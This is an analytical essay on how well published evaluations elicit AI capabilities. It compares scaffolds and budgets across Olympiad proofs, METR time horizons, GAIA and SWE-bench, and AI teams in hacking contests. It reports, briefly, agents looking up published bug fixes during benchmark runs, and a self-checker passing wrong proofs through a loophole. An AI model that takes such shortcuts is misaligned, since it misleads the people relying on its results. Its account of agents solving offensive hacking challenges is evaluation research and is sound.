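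Two other caveats matter little for this comparison. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks that they considered unsolvable in their set-up, mostly because the tasks needed internet resources that no longer existed. Counting all 15 as failures would still leave the best agent with 81 out of 100, though it would narrow the lead over EnIGMA, an earlier and more elaborate agent that solved 72 out of 100. The models may also have seen some answers in training. An agent asked to submit flags without working on the tasks got nine right, though seven of those tasks looked easy enough to solve almost immediately. Memorised answers would have helped GPT-4o in the old agent too, so they probably explain little of the rise from 43 to 79.

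### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The first team in the mathematics case had already put real effort into elicitation. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025 had six problems that required full written proofs. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (*MathArena*, 2025) had each model write 32 proofs per problem and then compare its own proofs in pairs in a knockout tournament. Human experts graded the winning proof. One grader estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection.

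With it, GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%, according to *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025). None of these scores would have earned a bronze medal. (Balunovic and colleagues' own table gives Grok-4 only 5 points out of 42, about 12%.) Huang and Yang then put the same three models into their own pipeline, which solved five of the six problems with each model. That is 83%, although their paper gives 85.7%.

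The pipeline needs no tools and no further training. It consists of prompts to a single model, which plays every role:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer and to admit if the proof is incomplete.
2. It reviews and improves its own draft.
3. In the role of a strict grader, it goes through the draft line by line and writes a list of faults. It must classify each as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is too thin. It may not fix anything.
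4. Optionally, it reviews the list and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution using the list, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

If a run fails, the whole procedure starts again.

The second step matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and Huang and Yang found that it nearly always used them all on the first draft without finishing the problem. MathArena had the model write 32 separate drafts, each of which could run out of tokens at the same stage. The pipeline instead lets the model continue from where it stopped.

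Huang and Yang's pipeline also uses far more computing power than MathArena's method, which needs about 63 requests per problem to generate 32 proofs and compare them in a knockout. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the pipeline at around 20 rounds per run and up to 100 runs, which could mean thousands of requests for one problem. It estimates the pipeline's budget at over $300 per problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a later set of Olympiad-style problems. MathArena spent about $108 on a pass through all six Olympiad problems with the same model, or $18 each. The prices and problems differ, but the pipeline probably cost more than fifteen times as much per problem. Huang and Yang's result therefore shows that MathArena's scores were a poor guide to what someone with a larger budget could get. Because a ceiling is defined for a stated budget, the result doesn't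 show that MathArena could have done much better with the money it spent.

The scoring differs too. MathArena averaged four runs and gave partial credit, while Huang and Yang repeated the procedure to obtain a correct solution and published the proofs as their evidence. In their first experiments, they gave Gemini hints for two problems, suggesting induction for one and analytic geometry for the other. They later solved both without hints, using more computation.

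OpenAI released GPT-5 after the Olympiad, so its training data may have included the problems. Huang and Yang argue that the comparison is still fair because contamination would have raised MathArena's score too. This is only partly convincing, because a model that has partly memorized a solution might fail to reproduce it in one pass but recover it over twenty rounds of correction, so contamination could help the pipeline more than the baseline. But the case for the pipeline doesn't depend on GPT-5, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the contest and also solved five problems.

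All three models failed on Problem 6. Huang and Yang take this as a sign that some kinds of combinatorial reasoning are still hard for these models. They may be right, but all three attempts used the same pipeline, so the failure could also be due to the pipeline.

### What happened when others ran the pipeline

The best evidence for the pipeline comes from MathArena, which ran the published code on the International Mathematics Competition for University Students in late July 2025 and had its own experts grade the answers. Huang and Yang had released the code before the contest, so they could not have tuned it to the problems. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants. Huang and Yang give the base model's score as 57.7%, or 92nd place. The first team thus confirmed that the second team's method greatly improved the model's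 score.

The pipeline did much worse on harder problems. Dang and colleagues report that it scored only 24% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of 30 problems, when experts graded the proofs. Its internal checker had given full marks five times in a row to solutions for 28 of the problems, and most of those solutions were wrong. The five checks come from one model with one prompt, so they miss the same kinds of errors, much as similar teams do. Dang and colleagues use the term "cognitive well" for this result, in which the model revises a wrong proof until its own checker no longer detects the flaw. They traced the false passes to a loophole in the checker's prompt.

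Their remedy is to take the doubtful steps out of a proof and state each as a separate conjecture. Fresh copies of the model, which have not seen the proof, then try both to prove and to disprove each conjecture. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this more than doubled the expert-graded score of Huang and Yang's pipeline at roughly a tenth of the cost. Huang and Yang had already got far more out of the model than the first team did, and this time a bigger budget cannot explain the gain.

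The size of the gain also depends on the model and the task. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena's team tested a shortened version of the pipeline on false statements, which a model should refuse to prove. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 13.8% to 34.8% and Step 3.5 Flash from 7.1% to 27.8%, but GLM 5.1 only went from 12.1% to 12.5%. The models mostly tried to repair their faulty proofs instead of questioning the statement. On other problem sets, the pipeline gave Gemini 3 Flash modest gains that levelled off early, and a different scaffold did better. Newer models also need less of this help on contest problems. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, so a better scaffold could add almost nothing to its score.

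### When the model changes as well

Unlike the re-tests above, one by the research organisation RAND changed the model as well as the method, so it can't be used to compare old and new methods on one model. In an earlier RAND study, people had tried hacking challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Even with eight hours and some technical background, they almost never solved the harder ones, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and a person stepping in only when a process hung.

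The newer models may have been much more capable, or the 2025 models might have done nearly as well if they had been able to run commands themselves instead of advising a person. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code and the 2026 models as chatbots would separate the two explanations. One successful run also benefited from progress that a different model had left on the target system. For someone deciding how worried to be about amateur hackers, the cause of the change matters less than how quickly it happened, since the earlier result was out of date within a year.

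Much of the academic literature has the same problem. Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers published up to April 2026 and compared the models in 12,668 of them with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. These figures rely heavily on estimated test dates, because fewer than a fifth of the full-text articles include test dates. Among the 746 papers that give a date and use a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, or the estimated dates may be too late, which would exaggerate the gap.

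Even the smaller figure means a typical paper tests a model that is already behind, and any shortfall in elicitation adds to the gap. Yet about half the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. When a later team gets a much higher score than such a paper reported, a reader can't assume that the first team elicited its model badly. Gringras and Salahshoor did not re-run any of the evaluations, so their audit doesn't show how many of the conclusions would change with a current model or a better scaffold.

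### How often first scores are too low

Petrov and Volkov suggest that later teams may do better because they know more about using the model, put in more effort or get lucky. A much higher score from a later team doesn't prove that the first team was careless, since the first team could not have had knowledge that only became available later.

A few striking cases do not show how common large shortfalls are. Teams tend to choose tests with suspiciously low scores, as Glazunov and Brand did, and a team that spends five weeks without beating the old score has little to publish. As a hypothetical example, suppose teams re-run 100 tests and find a large gain in 10. If they publish all 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, readers see large gains in 10 of 19 re-runs, or 53%, when the true rate is 10%. Some null results do get published, including one from METR on specialised scaffolds,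 but nobody knows how many go unpublished.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because teams quietly correct many low scores before anyone sees them. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives an unusually frank list of MathArena's own mistakes, most of which it caught before publication. The phrase "think step by step" in the prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too soon, and MathArena noticed only because the model's score was well below the one Google reported. Claude Opus 4.6 kept running out of tokens until maintainers of other benchmarks pointed out that it needed an outdated setting, which the software warned against using. One mistake reached the public leaderboard: MathArena had allowed 20 tool calls per problem on a set of programming puzzles, which was enough for the models of September 2025. Months later, a user reported that some open models seemed to be scoring too low. Raising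 the limit to 200 took DeepSeek-v3.2 from 25% to 50%.

In each of these cases, someone outside the original team had a higher score or better information to compare with the team's result. A team testing a model for a dangerous capability may have neither, particularly if it is the first to run the test. To find out how often such teams greatly underestimate a capability, someone would have to choose published tests at random, re-run them on a budget fixed in advance, and report every result, including those that showed no improvement.

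## One evaluator running several scaffolds on the same model

If a team has no other team's score to compare with its own, it can repeat the test with other people's scaffolds, keeping the model, the tasks and ideally the budget the same. This takes fewer resources than finding other teams, and unlike the re-runs from 2024 and 2025, it changes only the scaffold.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

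METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success.

METR made most of its measurements with two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct, as METR used it, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Some readers suspected that these scaffolds understated what the models could do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

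In February 2026 METR compared its own two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex. It already had results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and preliminary measurements suggested that these were the better pairings. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which tasks are in the test. Each bootstrap sample is a new task list of the same length, drawn at random from the real one with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator recalculates both time horizons on many such lists and counts how often each scaffold's is longer. Two equally good scaffolds would each win about half the samples. By the usual standard, the difference is statistically significant if a scaffold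 wins more than 97.5% or fewer than 2.5% of them. Claude Code won about half of its samples. Triframe beat Codex in more than half, but the result was well short of significance. These percentages measure how consistently one scaffold came out ahead, not the size of its lead.

METR checked whether it had put the new scaffolds at a disadvantage. It read transcripts from tasks on which they did much worse than its own scaffolds, found that the scoring software had rejected some correct answers for containing spaces or line breaks, and corrected those scores. It also checked the token budget, which was 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Claude Code's performance was still rising near the end of its budget, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, which barely changed the time horizon.

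Other parts of METR's setup may also have lowered the agents' scores. METR describes its versions of both agents as unpolished and thinks that small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could help moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might also do better in Codex than plain GPT-5, though METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. People mostly use these products interactively, but METR's tasks have no user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help.

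An earlier check supported the same conclusion. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold and under an hour with Codex, although the two task sets were not identical. Together, these results make it unlikely that METR's published figures were far too low because it had not used a commercial scaffold. They are weaker evidence about modest differences, since the 95% confidence interval on the 2 hours 42 minutes ran from 75 to 350 minutes. Comparisons between scaffolds are somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both sides. METR now tries candidate scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, on a small set of practice tasks before measuring a model on the main set.

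### A gap of 14 or 28 points on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that may require searching the web, reading files and running code. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each. The baseline scaffold was an existing ReAct loop. In the second scaffold, a planner wrote the next steps, an actor carried them out and a rater decided whether the answer was good enough. The third wrote one plan and then executed it. The same model played every role within a scaffold.

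The table gives accuracy on Level 2. Where a software defect ended runs early, the first figure counts those runs as failures and the figure in brackets excludes them.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% (51%) | 22% (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% (74%) | 60% (71%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% (84%) | 66% (82%) |
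| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Starace's headline figure for Opus 4.7 is a 28-point gap between scaffolds, from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. However, 43 of the 258 runs with the planner, actor and rater ended because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library could not read. The error ended none of the ReAct runs, which used a different web tool. The true gap is 14 points if all 43 runs would have failed anyway, and 31 if all would have succeeded. The 28-point figure assumes that they would have succeeded about as often as the other runs. That may be slightly generous, because the error followed the trimming of long histories, and long runs probably involve harder questions.

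The tools are a bigger problem because the ReAct baseline had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. For Opus, the two scaffolds with the same tools scored 84% and 82%, so almost the entire gap is between one set of tools and the other. These runs can't show how much of that gap comes from the planning. Haiku's results are better evidence that structure matters, since its scores with identical tools were 51% and 24%. Gemini's differed by 11 points in the opposite direction.

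Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to save money, although the registered plan was to leave it on. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may replace some of the thinking the model would otherwise do itself. If so, the gap would be smaller in normal use.

The smaller gaps in the study, such as GPT-5.5's 6 points, are weak evidence of any real difference between scaffolds. The gap is the best score minus the worst, so noise would produce one even if all three scaffolds were equally good. That gap would average about 1.7 standard deviations if the noise is normal and independent. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the Level 2 results don't support that. With the broken runs left out, the gap was 28 points for Opus and 26 for Haiku, the weakest model.

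### Coding agents with similar scores and different costs

At a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose solved 48% and both OpenCode and OpenHands solved 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, the figures were 38%, 46% and 46%. The 95% confidence interval on the 8-point gap ran from 0 to 18 points. (Their breakdown of outcomes has slightly different counts, which would make that gap 10 points.)

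Reported token use differed far more. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with either model, at 1.15 million against 28,000 with Qwen. Part of this gap is probably due to how the tokens were counted. Goose's total is roughly 13,000 tokens per task, or a little over 700 per turn. An agent normally sends its instructions and the whole history back to the model at every turn. Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that even the most minimal scaffold they tested sent about 800 tokens of instructions each time, before any history. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible contributor but consider the ratio robust.

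Liu and Han included reruns with nothing changed, which the other comparisons lacked. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a bare scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from public Python projects. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same scaffold. Swapping the model changed 26%.

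Liu and Han ran one of their models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, twice on 445 easier tasks in each of three scaffolds. In the first run, its scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that disappeared when Liu and Han combined the two runs. If they had looked only at the second run, they would have reported that the scaffold affected the score.

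Some differences between scaffolds were too large to dismiss as noise, but their direction depended on the model. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others with Qwen3.8-27B, and 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. A plausible cause of the Qwen deficit is that Claude Code told the model to continue when its response hit the length limit, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit, 33 failed. Raising the limit and rerunning the affected tasks increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but is not quite statistically significant.

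The cost gap between scaffolds also varied by model. The most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5.

### Scores that change with the hardware

The computer that runs a test can affect the score, even when the model, scaffold and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each come with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic tried six settings, from strictly enforcing the recommendation to setting no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

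Under strict enforcement, the system killed a task as soon as its memory use exceeded the recommended amount, even for a moment. Such infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts. Allowing three times the recommended memory cut them to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra memory let the model use methods that it otherwise couldn't. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, which crashes unless plenty of memory is available. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch avoids the problem.

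The effect of extra resources depends on how much the tasks demand. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only about 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless both sides have documented and matched their settings. By that standard, many differences between scaffolds would be too small to interpret if the evaluator had run the scaffolds on different machines. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0.

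Internet access can matter far more than memory. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix for the bug in 312 of 439 attempts. Liu and Han discarded those results and cut off access.

### Why the results differ

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. A model can fix a bug in a Python project with little more than a command line, so extra tools may add nothing. A GAIA question may depend on finding one web page, so the choice of search tool matters. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on which models are better. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks, where 1 is perfect agreement.

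They also worked out why a longer test cannot fix this. Let *V* be the variance in ability between models, *W* the variance due to particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and *n* the number of scaffolds. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

*V* / (*V* + *W*/*n*)

If *V* and *W* are equal, two scaffolds cannot give a reliability above 0.67, however many tasks the evaluator adds. Six scaffolds raise the limit to 0.86.

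A second reason is the quality of the scaffolds. Liu and Han, like METR, compared scaffolds whose developers had already debugged them at length, while Starace compared an unmodified baseline with two new designs. In *AgencyBench*, a 2026 benchmark of long tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20.5% when moved from the researchers' own general scaffold to Anthropic's agent kit, though this test used only ten scenarios. The researchers suggest that Anthropic had trained the model to suit its kit, but a weak general scaffold would produce the same result. The biggest gains in the 2024 re-runs also came from replacing poor scaffolds. A good scaffold seems to help a lot when it replaces a poor one, but usually helps little when it replaces another good one.

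There are exceptions even among established scaffolds. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI ranks the scaffold as the biggest influence on the overall result. Liu and Han's findings suggest checking such gaps against a rerun, but these gaps are larger than noise usually produces on that benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that single runs of an unchanged agent on that benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6 points.

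Statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real difference, accounts for much of the rest. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With roughly 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Vats and Golev ran 50 tasks once each, so their results are compatible with no difference and with a fairly large one. A study of that size could easily find no significant difference even if the true shortfall were 10 points.

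### What a single evaluator cannot see

Three scaffolds run by one evaluator don't provide the same check as three teams, because the same evaluator chooses, configures and debugs them all. Any mistake in the shared set-up, such as a strict memory limit that lowers every scaffold's score by 6 points, adds to the shortfall they have in common, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal it.

Faulty tasks have the same effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking, so comparing the agents would not have revealed the defects. Likewise, when METR removed seven problematic tasks from its suite, the time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%.

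Connecting someone else's scaffold to a test also takes skill, and the evaluator may do it badly. Liu and Han cite an example from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing scaffolds on coding tasks. One scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that links it to the test, and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator who had stopped at the minimal adapter might have concluded that the scaffold was useless. METR's search for scoring errors guards against this, but METR knows its own scaffolds far better than it knows Claude Code, whose developers would probably have noticed other problems.

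Making a comparison fair can also hide differences. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions and the same four written guides to technique, which helps isolate the effect of the software. But rival teams would each have written their own instructions, and one team's might have worked better.

Most of these comparisons run a finished scaffold after repairing obvious faults. Their largest omission is the work a team does after seeing its first results. An evaluator could keep improving each scaffold for weeks, as Palisade's researchers did with their InterCode agent, but this would cost nearly as much as hiring several teams, and the same people would still decide which failures looked fixable.

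## AI teams in hacking contests against humans

An evaluator who can't afford to hire several teams can instead invite them to a contest, where each brings a system it has already built. Hacking contests suit this well because hundreds take place every year and many use new challenges. Humans work on the same problems, so an AI team gets a rank that people outside the field can understand. But the rank also depends on much besides the model and its elicitation.

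### How a capture-the-flag contest works

In the usual format, called Jeopardy style, the organisers give every team the same challenges and deadline. According to *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), a challenge consists of a short description and some files, such as a program, its source code or a recording of network traffic. Some challenges also have a live service that the team must attack, such as a website with a deliberate flaw. The team exploits the weakness to uncover the flag, a secret string of text, and submits it for points. The team with the most points wins, and speed usually breaks ties.

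Challenges come in categories such as cryptography, where the team breaks a faulty encryption scheme, and reverse engineering, where it works out what a compiled program does without seeing the source code. Other categories cover websites and forensics (recovering evidence from files). Difficulty varies widely between contests, with picoCTF aimed at school pupils, CSAW at university students and DEF CON at experts.

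A few contests test defence instead. Each team runs a computer network and tries to keep its services working while experienced hackers attack it.

### Palisade's two contests of March 2025

Palisade Research and Hack The Box, a company that runs a hacking training platform, held the AI vs. Humans contest on 14–16 March 2025. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 cryptography and reverse engineering challenges, with $7,500 in prizes. They could solve all the challenges without connecting to another machine. Palisade wanted AI to be able to solve about half of them, so it set the difficulty by testing React&Plan, its agent from the InterCode work, on older challenges of the same type.

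Five days later, some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box contest with 62 challenges in a wider range of categories. Petrov and Volkov report the results of both contests.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans, solved out of 20 | Rank | Cyber Apocalypse, solved out of 62 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
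| FCT | 19 | 30 | did not enter | |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 | did not enter | |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | did not enter | |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | did not enter | |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade's Aider | did not enter | | 3 | 2,953 |

The AI vs. Humans contest was far too easy a test for the AI agents. Even the weakest agents solved 70% of the challenges, and the top four tied at one short of the maximum.

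The lower scores are more useful. React&Plan had solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, so Palisade could reasonably have used it alone and reported 14 out of 20, which is 25 percentage points below the best score. However, Palisade's other entry, an off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt for hacking contests, also solved 19. Petrov and Volkov say the result highlights the power of crowdsourcing, but none of the five outside teams solved more challenges than Palisade's second agent, so Palisade would have reached the same top score by trying one more scaffold in-house.

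Entrants also chose their own models, so some of the 25-point gap may reflect better models rather than better elicitation.

Development effort varied even more than the scores. CAI's makers spent about 500 developer-hours on their scaffold. The entrant behind Imperturbable spent 17, combining Claude Code with a modified version of EnIGMA and adjusting the prompts for each category. Most of the changes stopped the model from guessing flags, made it inspect the files before choosing a strategy, or recommended tools it could use more easily. Both agents solved 19 challenges, but CAI finished 13 places higher because it was faster. Both nearly completed the test, so the results can't show whether the other 483 hours also made CAI more capable.

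All the AI teams failed the same challenge. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, so this one was solvable. One advantage of including humans in the contest is that they show which of the tasks that every agent missed are solvable, though not whether the models could have solved them with better elicitation. Hack The Box guesses that the challenge required inspecting a program's memory while it ran, or untangling heavily scrambled code. The first guess assumes that the agents could only read code, which isn't true of Claude Code.

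In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's Claude Code, though the two had tied at 19 the week before. Petrov and Volkov attribute Palisade's poor results to a scaffold that wasn't designed to interact with outside machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. AI vs. Humans could not have revealed this problem, since none of its challenges required this.

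The flaw probably explains only part of the low score. Setting aside two thirds of the 62 challenges leaves about 21, and Palisade's best agent solved only 5. Compared with the previous week's challenges, those 21 may have been harder, or Palisade may have put less work into them.

The four scores also come from only two teams, because three of the entries were Palisade's and shared its mistake. CAI was the only entry from a team that had prepared for networked challenges. Treating the scores as four independent attempts would wrongly make it look like a lucky outlier among agents that mostly solve very little.

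CAI's score of 20 was itself well short of what the agent could have done. Its builders, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), report in *Cybersecurity AI* that they switched it off after three hours of a contest that lasted days. CAI was then in 22nd place, and it fell to 859th while the human teams kept working. So the spread in scores shows that Palisade's entries missed a lot, but the best score could probably have been much higher too, though how much higher is unknown.

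### Top 5% or top 13%

Petrov and Volkov describe CAI's 20th place in AI vs. Humans as a top-5% result, out of 403 registered teams. But only 158 teams solved any challenges, which puts CAI in the top 13% of those teams. In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI was in roughly the top 10% of the 8,129 registered teams and the top 21% of the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge.

Petrov and Volkov report both figures, but the more flattering one is in the abstract. The smaller denominator seems fairer, since many people who register for a free online contest never start. But it still includes teams that solved one easy challenge and left, so even the 13% figure is not a comparison with committed players alone.

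Nineteen human teams had perfect scores. CAI came 20th because it missed one flag and was the fastest of the teams that captured 19 flags. It was in 6th place when its makers paused it after three hours. If it had solved the last challenge by then, it might have finished in the top ten, although the difference in capability would have been only one challenge.

### The one-hour time horizon

Petrov and Volkov also used METR's method to convert the Cyber Apocalypse results into a time horizon. The AI vs. Humans results were unsuitable for this because the agents solved nearly every challenge. For human completion times, they used Hack The Box's measure of difficulty, which is how long the median participant takes from first opening a challenge's files to submitting its flag. The 50% time horizon was about an hour.

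The abstract says that agents can "reliably" solve challenges of this length. By construction, they fail half of them.

The bigger uncertainty is in the human times. They include time when a participant is asleep or working on something else, which makes challenges look longer than they are. But only people who eventually submit a flag have a finishing time. For a hard challenge, these are mostly strong players, so their times understate how long the median participant in the contest would have needed, if they finished at all. These errors have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

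METR compares AI with human experts, but anyone could enter Cyber Apocalypse, so Petrov and Volkov recalculated the horizon using only the top teams, with several cut-offs. The estimates stayed within a similar order of magnitude, though they could still differ several-fold.

On the AI side, the estimate has the same problems as the scores it is based on, since one team had stopped after three hours and the other could not reach most of the targets. The one-hour figure is best read as a minimum, on a rough scale, for what March 2025 agents could do on this kind of task.

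### Anthropic's entries

Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven contests during 2025. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026), written by a member of the attacking side in a 2026 defence contest, reports an eighth result.

| Contest | Challenges solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Western US college defence contest, qualifier (February 2025) | not applicable | 10th of 28 |
| picoCTF (March 2025) | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
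| AI vs. Humans (March 2025) | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| Western US college defence contest, regional final (March 2025) | not applicable | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF (April 2025) | 0 | |
| DEF CON qualifier (April 2025) | 0 | |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies (June 2025) | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |
| Western US college defence contest, regional final (March 2026) | not applicable | 5th of 9 |

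Within six weeks in the spring of 2025, Claude finished in the top 3% of one contest and solved nothing in two others. Nearly all of that gap must come from differences between the contests. The zeros are also hard to compare with human performance, because about 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF solved nothing either.

Anthropic is better placed than anyone to get good results from Claude, yet its account describes many ordinary mistakes. In picoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher pasted challenges into the chat website by hand, and much faster once it had a computer with standard hacking tools. In the first defence contest, the researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. In the second, one server displayed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in. The pictures of fish filled Claude's working memory, an automatic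 summary replaced them, and the next copy of Claude lost track of the login attempt.

In AI vs. Humans, Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher responsible was moving into a new apartment. Its entry was presumably FCT, which placed 30th and which Palisade lists as coming from a frontier laboratory. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have placed 22nd, and first among the AI teams, if it had started on time. The second claim doesn't quite fit Palisade's list, where another AI team, CAI, was 20th. The delay had nothing to do with the model, but it lowered Claude's finish by about eight places.

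### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box ran a much larger comparison, NeuroGrid, over 72 hours in November 2025. It had 36 challenges in nine categories and four difficulty levels. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* reports that 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge. People oversaw the AI teams' agents during the contest, so NeuroGrid, unlike AI vs. Humans, tested humans and AI working together.

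The AI teams' advantage shrank among stronger teams:

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human teams' |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

The figure of 3.2 depends partly on how Hack The Box calculated it. For each challenge, it divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human teams that did, then averaged these ratios. A challenge that almost nobody solves can dominate such an average. If 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 2% and 0.25% solve a hard one, the ratios are 2 and 8. These average to 5, although AI teams solve only about twice as many challenges per team as human teams do.

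Hack The Box publishes enough data for a rough comparison of AI and human teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved an average of 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Only 87 of the 120 AI teams and 441 of the 958 human teams solved any. Counting the rest as zeros lowers the averages to about 20% and 7%, and raises the ratio to about 2.7. A headline could use either ratio, but the lower one leaves out teams that solved nothing, including any that tried one challenge and gave up, and a larger share of the human teams solved nothing.

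The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. The top 5% is only about six AI teams, compared with 48 human teams, so the figure of 1.69 could easily have been different with a few different entrants.

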